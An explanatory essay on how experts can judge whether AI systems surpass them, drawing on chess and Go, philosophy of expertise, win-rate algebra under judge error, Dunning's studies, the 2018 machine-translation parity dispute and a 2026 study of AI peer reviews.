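# Judging whether an AI model surpasses top experts when experts are the only evaluators

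## What it means to surpass top experts, and why the judge matters

An AI model surpasses human experts at a task when its work is better than theirs. Comparing the two is much harder in some fields than in others. Chess results produce ratings that even much weaker players can compare, and a mathematical proof can be checked without relying on the checker's taste. But a diagnosis, a legal brief, a research plan or a referee's report on a scientific paper has no score, so other experts in the field decide whether it is good. When someone claims that a model has surpassed those same experts, they have to grade work that may be better than anything they could produce.

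For a long time, relying on experts to judge AI models caused little concern. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen describes how developers considered a fraud-detection model good if it matched professional fraud analysts, and a diagnostic model good if it agreed with experienced doctors. Often the experts labeled a set of cases in advance, and developers compared the model's answers with those labels. Huyen likens evaluating AI that is smarter than its evaluators to a student evaluating the teacher's solution.

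*Ground truth* is the correct answer, or the true quality of a piece of work, whether or not anyone can observe it. A *reference standard* is whatever a study treats as correct in place of ground truth. For a chest scan, the ground truth is whether the patient has a tumour. One study might use the majority verdict of three radiologists as its reference standard, another a biopsy, and another the patient's records two years later. Any of these standards can be wrong. An *answer key* is a reference standard made up of a list of answers that experts write or agree on, against which other answers are marked. The *judge* is the person or AI system that decides how good a piece of work is.

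The remaining terms describe ways to get closer to ground truth or to work without it. *Blinding* hides from the judge whether a model or a person produced each piece of work. A *win rate* is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's work, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how the study counted ties. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same work. *Outcome-based resolution* scores a prediction, idea or decision by what later happened. A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. An *AI grader* is a model that judges work by people or other models.

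### Chess with a score, and chess without one

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually clear demonstration of a model outperforming the people it learned from. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue written records of human games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The models saw only this text, without the rules or a view of the board. The researchers capped player ratings in the training data at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three levels whose ratings the researchers had already measured on Lichess. The models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, while the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

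Weak players blunder in different positions. A model that reproduces its sources' moves in the proportions in which they occur will also reproduce their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a model never beats its best source, because its expected score is the average of its sources' scores. If the model instead nearly always plays the move it rates most probable (sampling at low temperature), the effect is a majority vote among the players, which filters out blunders that few of them share. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed for lack of variety. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert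 could not.

Their definition is worth having in symbols. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the experts who produced the data and $\hat{f}$ the trained model, and let $R$ be the average reward that each earns on a set of test positions. The model "transcends" its sources when

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

Both sides of the inequality depend on a reward function that scores each move in each position independently of the opinions of the players in the data. In chess, this function comes from games. Without games, only the players rated under 1000 would be left to score the model.

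Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* imagines developers in 1970 measuring the progress of chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. At the time, programs such as Mac Hack VI won the occasional tournament but could not compete with grandmasters. The method would have worked for decades, since the grades would have ranked the programs more or less by their real strength. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters approved of were no longer always the moves that won. A decade later, every serious engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because engines play each other. Manheim points out that even a grandmaster who loses to an engine could not necessarily tell whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

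Outside chess, how much can go unnoticed depends on which outcomes people can eventually observe. Manheim's easiest case is the self-driving car, because accidents can be counted, although a speed limit keeps anyone from learning how much faster the car could safely go. A model that detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one is harder to judge. Its answer counts as an error against the radiologists' labels, and that is corrected only if someone checks a year later which patients fell ill. A model that recommends a treatment doctors consider wrong is the hardest to judge, because the doctors won't give the treatment and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

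Judges can often recognise work better than their own, though Manheim's argument tacitly assumes they cannot. A grandmaster may fail to find a winning move and still see why it wins once someone plays it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) treats this gap as a source of superhuman output, because people know more when they evaluate work than when they produce it, so a model trained on their evaluations can outdo the work they produce. Cunningham's example is a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he doubts the comparison was fair, since it is unclear what the human writers were aiming at. If he is right about the mechanism, grading fails somewhere above the judge's own level, later than Manheim's argument suggests. How far above is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by field. Grades still stop tracking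 quality at some point, and we cannot locate that point from the grades alone.

### Better than whom, and how often

*Above-expert performance* means doing a task better than a stated group of human experts. The group has to be stated because claims that sound alike can differ greatly. Cunningham distinguishes four such claims, each comparing the model's average squared error with a different human benchmark. The weakest is that the model errs less than the experts do on average. The second is that it errs less than the experts' averaged answer, which is roughly what a panel would give if its members voted without talking. The third is that it errs less than the best single expert. The most demanding is that it errs less than a composite person who, on every question, gives the answer of whichever expert was closest to the correct answer.

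Suppose three experts each estimate two quantities, A and B. The first is exactly right on A and 6 too high on B. The second is 6 too high on A and exactly right on B. The third is 3 too low on both. A model that misses each by 2 has an average squared error of 4.

| Benchmark | Average squared error | Does the model beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 15 | Yes |
| Best single expert | 9 | Yes |
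| Panel (averaged answer) | 1 | No |
| Best expert on each question | 0 | No |

This model outperforms the best expert in the group, but a hospital that already pools its experts' opinions would lose accuracy by switching to it. The middle two rows could be in a different order in another case. The panel does well here because its members err in opposite directions. If they had all erred the same way, averaging would have cancelled little of the error, and the best individual could have been more accurate than the panel.

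The chess result of Zhang and colleagues is a claim about the best single expert. Only the bottom row of the table means beating all the humans together, and Cunningham thinks a model will not reach it through noise reduction and pooled specialisms, the easy routes to the other three rows. He also notes that on some tasks no model can beat all the humans together. For example, a sentence means more or less what competent readers take it to mean, so human judgement of its meaning is the ground truth and no model can be more accurate.

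A claim to surpass experts also has to cover more than one piece of work. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) asks whether Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, would count as good at chess if it turned out to lose to some amateur. Burden answers by distinguishing performance, the score on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability that an evaluator has to infer from scores on tasks of known difficulty. Two systems that both score 99% may differ widely in capability if the test had few items hard enough to separate them. One brilliant diagnosis therefore establishes little, and a high average may hide a class of cases where any junior doctor would do better. Inferring capability this way is difficult for expert work because someone has to know how hard each task is, and nobody can judge that reliably above the experts' own level.

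### Recognising an expert from below

Philosophers have long worried about unqualified judges. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates examines the idea that wisdom is knowledge about knowledge, an ability to tell who knows something and who does not. He argues that a wise man with this ability but no medical training could not tell a real physician from a pretender. The wise man might see that the physician has knowledge of some kind. But sciences differ by their subject matter, so to find out whether this knowledge is medicine, he would have to ask about health and disease, and he could not assess the answers. Socrates concludes that, "like any other artist, he will only know his fellow in art". Convening a panel of specialists today rests on much the same idea, that doctors can recognise other doctors.

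Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about the outsider. He considers a novice who faces two experts with incompatible views and asks what evidence the novice could use to trust one over the other, without becoming an expert himself. He lists five kinds:

1. the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from further experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", including the credentials they confer;
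4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that they belong to the field of expertise and a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Statements a novice can check are *exoteric*. If an expert rebuts all of her opponent's points and the opponent rebuts none of hers, the novice may still have an indirect reason to trust her, though Goldman concedes that polish and coaching can create the same impression.

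Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis $H$ and the novice then learns that Y believes it as well. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds something only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false}).$$

If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's opinion adds no information, and neither would a hundred more like it. Additional judges are valuable when they have some degree of independence. Two judges have fully *independent errors* when, given the true answer, their errors are no more likely to coincide than chance predicts. Experts who read the same textbooks and trained in the same hospitals seldom meet that condition.

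Goldman puts most weight on track records, because a statement that novices can't check (an esoteric one) can become one they can check (an exoteric one) at another time or place. Take the claim that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but an ordinary person in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps making esoteric statements that later become exoteric and prove right must have some way of knowing that others lack, and a novice can recognize this without understanding how it works.

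Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a novice needs expertise to apply any of Goldman's five criteria where it matters. A well-prepared lobbyist can also produce smooth rebuttals. Judging whether a consensus is suspiciously uniform requires knowing how much scientists in that field should defer to each other, which differs between glaciologists and computational linguists. In persistent disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of being in somebody's pay. Even track records need interpreting. If your new brake pads work, that shows your mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that you needed new ones. Levy thinks people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have to new sources.

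Levy is persuasive about disputes that drag on, such as the one over whether lockdowns did more good than harm, where experts cannot agree on what happened even afterwards. His argument is weaker against the eclipse example. He allows that anyone can read some records, but replies that disputes of that kind tend not to last because people have already used the record to settle them. This explains which disputes remain open, but Goldman's method still works wherever the outcome is visible and bears on the question someone actually asked. The brake pads example shows that the second condition can fail.

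### When the judge is an expert and the candidate may be better

Goldman's novice has the advantage of knowing he is a novice, so he does not use his own opinions about medicine to decide between two doctors. Experts judging other experts do start from their own opinions. Goldman sets their case aside as a separate problem and, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls their method *calibration*. In direct calibration, a scientist rates a colleague by checking the colleague's views against her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on other scientists' ratings of the colleague, having first rated those scientists by her own views.

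Relying on an expert's judgment is sensible when the candidate and the judge are roughly equal. When the candidate has more knowledge, the judge will disagree with it in exactly the cases where that extra knowledge matters, and will count those cases as mistakes. A verdict of "wrong" doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or was right about something the judge missed. Agreement doesn't help much either. If a study scores answers by how well they match an expert's, no model can score higher than the expert would by marking her own answers. The judge's errors can raise or lower the measured result, depending on which answers they affect.

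In Goldman's sense, a statement is esoteric relative to a person who cannot check it. A statement about a shadow on a scan may be esoteric for a patient, who has to take it on trust, but not for a radiologist, who can check it. If a model can reliably read patterns that no radiologist can, statements about those patterns are esoteric for radiologists too, and the whole profession consists of novices with respect to them. Plato's rule that practitioners recognise each other does not help here, because it applies to fellow practitioners and not to someone who has surpassed them. Unlike Goldman's novice, the radiologists may not realise that they are novices, because their training still gives them an opinion about the shadow, and it will feel as reliable as their opinions usually are.

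### What hangs on it

The chess models surpassed the humans whose data they learned from, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated cases. Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional facts, created artificial experts who each knew part of it and were wrong about the rest, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is another case of the majority vote, which Abreu and colleagues distinguish from two other ways a model can surpass its experts: learning from whichever expert writes most about a topic, provided experts stick to what they know, and combining facts held by different experts to answer a question none could answer alone.

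All of this work had ground truth, which came from game results in one case and was invented by the researchers in the other. Most professional work has no comparable ground truth, and Cunningham observes that many benchmarks use human labels as the truth, "meaning we wouldn't know when computers do pass us by". On such a benchmark, scores could level off in the same way whether a model stopped improving at expert level or continued past it. The plateau is therefore not evidence of a human ceiling, since it could reflect a limit of the test rather than of the model.

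Forecasts raise the same problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", defined as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, had used a weaker definition, "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A test whose highest possible result is expert level could in principle confirm that an AI meets the April definition, but not the November one. Lifland and colleagues define a related milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, differently, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI without its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. This definition depends on a choice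 that has consequences for the company instead of on grades for individual pieces of work, although the company still has to judge which team is better.

One reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* wanted something more concrete, and asked whether the forecast meant that an AI would be able to design a mechanical assembly with hundreds of parts as well as an expert engineer. As an example of what would count, the reader suggested having an AI design and program a robot that wins a university-level robotics competition.

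## How judging errors hide real superiority or create a false one

Suppose a model and a group of experts do the same 100 tasks, with one expert per task. For each task, a judge picks the better work without knowing who produced it, and the model wins 70 times. That figure depends on both how good the model is and how good the judge is, and some short algebra separates the two.

Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the model's work is truly better, and $a$ the probability that the judge picks the better work. To keep things simple, one piece in each pair is always better and the judge may not declare a tie. The model can win a pair in two ways. Either its work is better and the judge sees that, which happens in a share $ap$ of all pairs, or its work is worse and the judge gets it wrong, which happens in a share $(1-a)(1-p)$. The observed win rate $w$ is the sum:

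$$w = ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

Each pair contains one expert's work, so a $p$ above one half means the model usually beats a typical member of the group. It may still lose to the best experts in the group or to a panel.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more useful form:

$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a judge picks the better output in a pair with probability $a$, the model's observed lead over a 50% win rate is its true lead multiplied by $2a-1$. This factor falls from 1 for a perfect judge to 0 for one who guesses at random. A judge who is right 75% of the time halves the lead, so a model that is truly better in 90% of pairs wins only 70% of them.

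This error is random in that the judge is equally likely to miss the better work whichever side produced it. If the judge does better than chance, random error shrinks the expected lead but cannot reverse it. Luck can still put the weaker side ahead in a small test. Judging more pairs makes that less likely but does not undo the shrinkage. After ten thousand pairs, the model in the example would still be winning 70%. The margin of error would be smaller, but 70% would still understate the model's true win rate.

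### Estimating the judge's accuracy from agreement

Without ground truth nobody can look up $a$, but it leaves a trace in how often judges agree. Two judges who compare the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, their rate of agreement $A$ is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

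OpenAI reported 71% agreement among the professionals who graded GDPval, its comparison of models' work with experts'. At that rate, $a$ is about 0.82. A model that is better in every pair would then win only 82% of them, and a model that won 70% would truly be better in about 81%.

The equation for $a$ has a second solution, 0.18, because two judges who reliably pick the worse work agree just as often as two who reliably pick the better. Agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases, so anyone who uses the formula has to assume that the judges pick the better work more than half the time. That assumption is safe for work around the judges' own level but in doubt for work above it.

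Independence is also a strong assumption, because some pairs are harder than others and judges tend to go wrong on the same ones. For example, judges might see at once which work is better in 42% of pairs and toss a coin for the rest. They would agree on all the clear pairs and half of the others, which again gives 71% agreement. But they would be right only 71% of the time, not the 82% implied by independence. If the model does equally well on the clear and the unclear pairs, a 70% win rate then means that its work was better in about 98% of all pairs. So even when the judges favour neither side, the standard correction can be much too small.

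A win rate can also be too high for the formula. If judges who agree 71% of the time prefer a model in 90% of pairs, no value of $p$ fits, because random error allows a win rate of at most 82%. These pairs may have been easier to judge than the ones on which the researchers measured agreement. If not, the judges are biased towards the model.

### Errors that take a side

To allow for a lean, the judge needs two accuracies. Let $a_M$ be the probability that she picks the model's work when it is better, and $a_E$ the probability that she picks the expert's work when that is better:

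$$w = a_M\,p + (1-a_E)(1-p).$$

Suppose the model's work is better than the expert's in every pair, but it is beyond the judge's own level and she recognises it as better only 40% of the time. The model then wins 40% of the pairs and appears to be worse than the expert. The judge's accuracy when the expert's work is better makes no difference, because the expert's work is never better in this example.

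A judge who guessed which work was better would be right half the time. One who is right only 40% of the time must have an opinion that misleads her. For example, if the better of two treatment plans breaks a rule that a doctor learned and still believes, she can pick the better plan less often than a layperson who is guessing.

Such a judge can also make progress look like decline. If she recognises slightly better work 80% of the time and far better work 40% of the time, a model's win rate will fall from 80% to 40% when its work goes from always slightly better to always far better.

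Errors that favor the model can create a false lead. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the judge prefers the more polished work, which is always the model's, and that she judges the other 70% perfectly. A model that is better in 40% of pairs then wins 58% of them ($0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.58$). It would win half the pairs even if it were better in only 29%. Polish is a likely source of error because training on people's approval rewards it.

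Correcting for random error makes this case worse. An analyst who sees the 58%, assumes that the judges are 82% accurate and applies the first formula will conclude that the model was better in 62% of pairs. The truth was 40%. In fact the same 58% is compatible with very different models:

| What the judge does | Model truly better in | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better work | 58% of pairs | 58% |
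| Picks the better work 82% of the time | 62% | 58% |
| Lets polish decide 30% of pairs for the model, judges the rest perfectly | 40% | 58% |
| Recognises the model's better work 58% of the time | 100% | 58% |

Adding judges reduces only random error. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right more than 90% of the time. But if each recognises the model's better work only 40% of the time, a majority of three recognises it 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%, so enlarging such a panel makes it wrong more often. High agreement doesn't rule out this problem, because judges misled by the same polish will agree with each other.

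### Marking against a faulty answer key

Errors in answer keys raise the same problem. On a test of 100 questions whose key has 10 wrong entries, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90. An expert who trained in the same tradition as the people who wrote the key might give the same ten wrong answers and get credit for them. If she also makes five mistakes on the other questions, she scores 95, five points more than the model, even though she answered only 85 questions correctly.

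If the ten wrong entries in the key had been typing errors, she would have had no reason to share them. She would have lost about a tenth of her marks, like everyone else, and scored about 77 to the model's 90. Scattered errors in a key lower every score and leave the ranking roughly unchanged, but errors that one candidate shares with the key can change it.

The ten per cent error rate is invented, but audits of real keys do find mistakes. Any error rate limits what a good score can mean. Nobody can score above 90 on this key without repeating some of its errors, so a model that climbs from 90 to 95 agrees more with the key's authors but is less often correct.

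### How well people recognise better work

The argument so far depends on invented numbers like the 40%. The psychologist David Dunning has studied how people actually judge work better than their own. In *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), he reviewed research on what he calls flawed evaluators, people who have to judge expertise with imperfect expertise of their own. He concluded that most people fail to recognise genius in others and superior ideas. He also warned organisations against relying on the wisdom of crowds when too few people can identify the best idea, as with the nine judges above.

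Dunning describes the central experiment in an interview with SmartPlanet, *Q&A*. His team tested people on logical reasoning, then showed them other students' completed tests of the same kind, with scores from very poor to perfect, and asked how many answers each student had got right. People judged the poor tests well and could tell when a student had 4 right out of 20, but on average they thought a student with a perfect 20 had 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for a correct estimate did not help. People also agreed on who the worst performers were but disagreed about the best.

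Dunning's explanation is that people mistake a correct answer for an error when it differs from their own. Simple arithmetic shows that this could produce both results. Suppose a judge would get 12.5 of the 20 questions right herself and gives credit wherever another student's answer matches hers. She will credit the perfect paper with 12.5 right answers. On a paper with 4 right, she will recognise 2.5 of them, but she will also credit some wrong answers that match her own. If that happens on a quarter of the questions they both miss, it adds 1.5 and brings her total to exactly 4. The marks she wrongly gives the weak paper offset those she wrongly withholds, but the perfect paper has no wrong answers for her to credit, so its score stays too low.

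Some of the shortfall may arise because nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so even unbiased guesses would be too low on average. Still, seven or eight marks out of 20 is a lot for this to explain. Guesses about a paper with 4 right answers have more room to be too high than too low, yet people guessed that score about right.

The experiment shows judges narrowing the gap between papers more than reversing their order. People still put the perfect paper well ahead of the paper with 4 right. The best work loses only when a rival shares the judge's mistakes, as the expert shared those in the faulty key. The imagined judge would give a copy of her own paper 20 out of 20. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) summarises the research more strongly, saying that groups quickly spot their weak members but see the best member's decisions as potential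 mistakes. The paper's own data do not test this, because Slovenian school-leavers rated themselves and, in one class, each other on traits such as interpersonal skill, with no right answers to compare against.

An older experiment shows how much the judge's own ability matters. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later they invited back the top and bottom quarters, 36 people, and asked each to mark five other students' tests. The strong students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the weak students' at 0.37. Over the five tests, the weak students' marks were off by a total of 17 points and the strong students' by 9. Even the strong students were far from perfect, though they were mostly marking work below their own level.

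After looking at the five tests, the strong students raised their estimates of their own standing because they could see that the others had done worse. The weak students did not lower theirs. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reports the same pattern among medical students who watched videos of one another interviewing patients. People learned nothing from better work when they could not see what was better about it. An expert shown a superior answer by a model could likewise fail to see what is better about it.

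### Errors that judges miss, and answers they can check

Judges can also miss mistakes in a piece of work. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors noticed more than six. Students caught 92% of the glove errors that instructors saw, but only 24% of the errors with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. A model that mostly makes the kinds of mistakes its judges overlook will seem better than it is, and here too the judges will agree with one another.

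Omissions are even harder to notice. Caputo and Dunning had people search for words in a grid of letters, as in Boggle. The players thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. When they rated their own performance, they gave weight to the words they had found but none to the words they had missed. They lowered their ratings after the researchers showed them the full list.

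Encouragingly, the players recognised on sight the words they had failed to find, because checking a word is much easier than finding it. In the logic test, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as producing it, people judged poorly. So whether a judge recognises superior work probably depends less on how far it exceeds her own level than on whether it comes with something she can check. Another lawyer can look up a decisive precedent cited in a legal brief, but a scientist reviewing a research plan has no similar way to check a hunch about which experiment will work.

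Expertise may help more with rejecting bad work than with recognising good work. In a talk printed in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning describes showing one group a set of scientific headlines and another group the same headlines with their claims reversed. If people had no bias towards believing things, the shares who accepted a headline and its opposite would average 50%, but the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at spotting the true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting the false ones. Such a judge can be relied on to catch a model's blunders but is less useful for deciding which of two sound answers is better.

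### What the statistical criticisms leave standing

Dunning is best known for a different finding, the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who perform worst overestimate themselves the most. Fortune (2023) recounts that in the original logic test, students in the bottom quarter averaged 10 right answers out of 20 and those in the top quarter averaged 17, but both groups guessed that they had about 14. The effect has drawn heavy criticism, and it matters which of Dunning's claims the criticism affects.

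The main objection is that chance alone can produce a graph of this kind. The bottom quarter of a class stands, on average, at the 12.5th percentile. If everyone guessed their own rank at random, the average guess would be the 50th percentile, and the bottom quarter would seem to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points. PsyPost sets out this argument and describes a study done with the researcher Ed Nuhfer, in which students marked each of their answers on a science test as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". Only 16.5% of the bottom quarter significantly overestimated their score.

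A related problem is regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the day, which their self-estimates don't reflect, so those estimates look inflated. Dunning replies that correcting for unreliable test scores hardly changes the pattern, and that calling it regression relabels it without explaining why people's estimates follow their results so loosely. The pattern also held when his team offered $30 for a self-estimate within 5% of the true score and $100 for an exact one. Nobody won the $100. Other critics think that everyone is about equally bad at guessing their rank, and that people guess high on tasks that seem easy and low on tasks that seem hard.

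The most careful test is *Skill and self-knowledge* by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022). They gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible answers each. To avoid the regression problem, they measured skill on 48 puzzles and everything else on another 90, including people's confidence in each answer, rated from 1 to 4. The classic effect appeared, but differences in self-insight did not cause it, and weak performers were less confident than strong ones. They conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact.

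But McIntosh and colleagues also found that people who did worse on the puzzles were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a correlation of about 0.67 between the two abilities. They consider this unsurprising, since people who lack the information to find the right answer also lack the information to know when they have it. This is the result that matters for judging. The criticisms weaken the idea that incompetent people are especially blind to their own incompetence, but they do not show that a person can reliably mark answers she could not have worked out, and they do not apply to the experiments in which people marked someone else's test.

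Those experiments are limited because the judges were students taking short tests with a single right answer, not professionals with years of practice and time to argue. It is still unknown how often a radiologist or a patent lawyer recognises work better than her own.

### Chess, Go and move 37

Board games should be a good place to measure this, because players have ratings and engines can check the moves. An experimenter could ask players of known strength to grade moves by much stronger players. The closest evidence is about which moves people admire, rather than whether they grade moves correctly. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) describes a system that predicts which moves users of the Lichess server will see as brilliant. The system predicts that a move will seem less brilliant when both a weak and a strong engine rate it highly. People apparently admire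 moves whose merit is not obvious, which suggests that they can appreciate at least some play better than their own. But Lichess users can also consult an engine, so they may admire a move because the engine rates it highly.

Chess players are slow to assume that someone else understands a position better than they do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, the researcher Patrick Heck puts players' overconfidence at 89 rating points. A player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score about 63% of the points between them. Chess players are this overconfident even though their results give them feedback on their skill, which few doctors or lawyers get as regularly.

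The best-known clash between expert opinion and a machine's play came in March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long considered this a poor choice so early in the game because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

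DeepMind's researchers later said that the part of AlphaGo they had trained on human games estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play that move. A test that scored moves by how closely they matched expert play, as an answer key does, would have given the move almost no credit. Manheim observes that when a chess program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, people no longer conclude that the program is wrong, because they have a long record of results to weigh against the grandmaster's opinion. In 2016 Go players were only beginning to build such a record for Go programs.

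Some experts changed their minds before the result was known. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, was puzzled by the move at first but soon found it beautiful. After studying how the stone worked with the others on the board, he could see its purpose. The win alone does not prove that the move was good, since the game lasted 211 moves and a stronger player can win despite a poor one. The match showed that AlphaGo was the stronger player over five games, but it takes further analysis to tell whether any one move was the best available.

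AlphaGo's strange moves were not always good. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo eventually resigned, Lee played an unexpected move at move 78. AlphaGo answered with a series of moves that looked like blunders to the commentators, and this time the commentators were right. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the game that the program had made a mistake on move 79 but had not detected it until about move 87.

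## Expert panels and expert-written answer keys

Researchers who use expert opinion as the reference standard either ask a panel to grade the model's work or have experts write an answer key beforehand.

To run a panel, researchers need judges whose expertise fits the work, since a heart specialist may know little more about a rare kidney disease than a family doctor. They then divide the work into units small enough to judge, and give the judges a rubric telling them what to look for. They use blinding where they can and measure inter-rater agreement on at least a sample of the work. They also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as taking a majority vote, having the judges discuss the case or averaging their scores.

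### Machine translation in 2018

A dispute over machine translation shows how much these choices matter. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated news as well as people did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and the human translators' scores. This test is lenient because less reliable judges make parity easier to claim.

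Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the machine and human translations. The translators had no significant preference when they compared single sentences for accuracy of meaning, but they preferred the human versions when they compared whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give one organisation two different names in the same article, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

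Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that some of the Chinese test text had itself been translated from English. Human translators did better than Microsoft's system on the text originally written in Chinese. The study also compared professional translators with non-experts as judges. The professionals agreed with one another more often and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. Microsoft's claim of parity therefore failed for the same system when the evaluation used better judges, longer units of text and only text originally written in Chinese.

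### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful recent panels, which judged peer reviews. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all with public referee reports and a public version of the manuscript from before the review. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts. They could also read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that the models could not find the referee reports.

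The researchers recruited 45 scientists by cold email. Each candidate saw a list of ten papers and named the ones they felt qualified to assess. About half of the recruits were faculty members, and nine were PhD students. Together they spent 469 hours on the work, about three hours per paper for each rater.

Scientists judged one criticism at a time, such as a missing control or a doubtful statistical test. The researchers split the human reports into criticisms by hand, at bullet points and at words such as "first" and "second". For each criticism, a scientist decided whether the main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2, and if the rating was above 0, decided whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, had a significance of 2 and had enough evidence. Each scientist also named the best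 and worst of the paper's human reviewers, of whom there were at most three.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

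On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best single reviewer of each paper, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.009$). The other two models' scores did not differ significantly from that reviewer's. All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but a larger share of their correct points were important.

The comparison favours the models in two ways. First, the models were instructed to be factually correct, raise only significant issues and support each one with detailed evidence, which are almost exactly the qualities the scientists later graded. The human referees were writing for editors and authors, and didn't know anyone would grade their reports this way. Second, the instructions limited each model to its five most important points, while human reports averaged 8.8 points and sometimes included minor corrections. A reviewer who leaves out small points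 will have a higher percentage of significant ones, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for the models. In absolute numbers, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259.

The scientists' overall impressions were also less favourable to the models. They judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the best human review in 48.6% of cases. Because this figure includes ties, it does not show that they preferred the model's reviews to the best human ones. GPT-5.2 wrote a short list with a high proportion of good points, but that is a narrower achievement than writing a better review overall.

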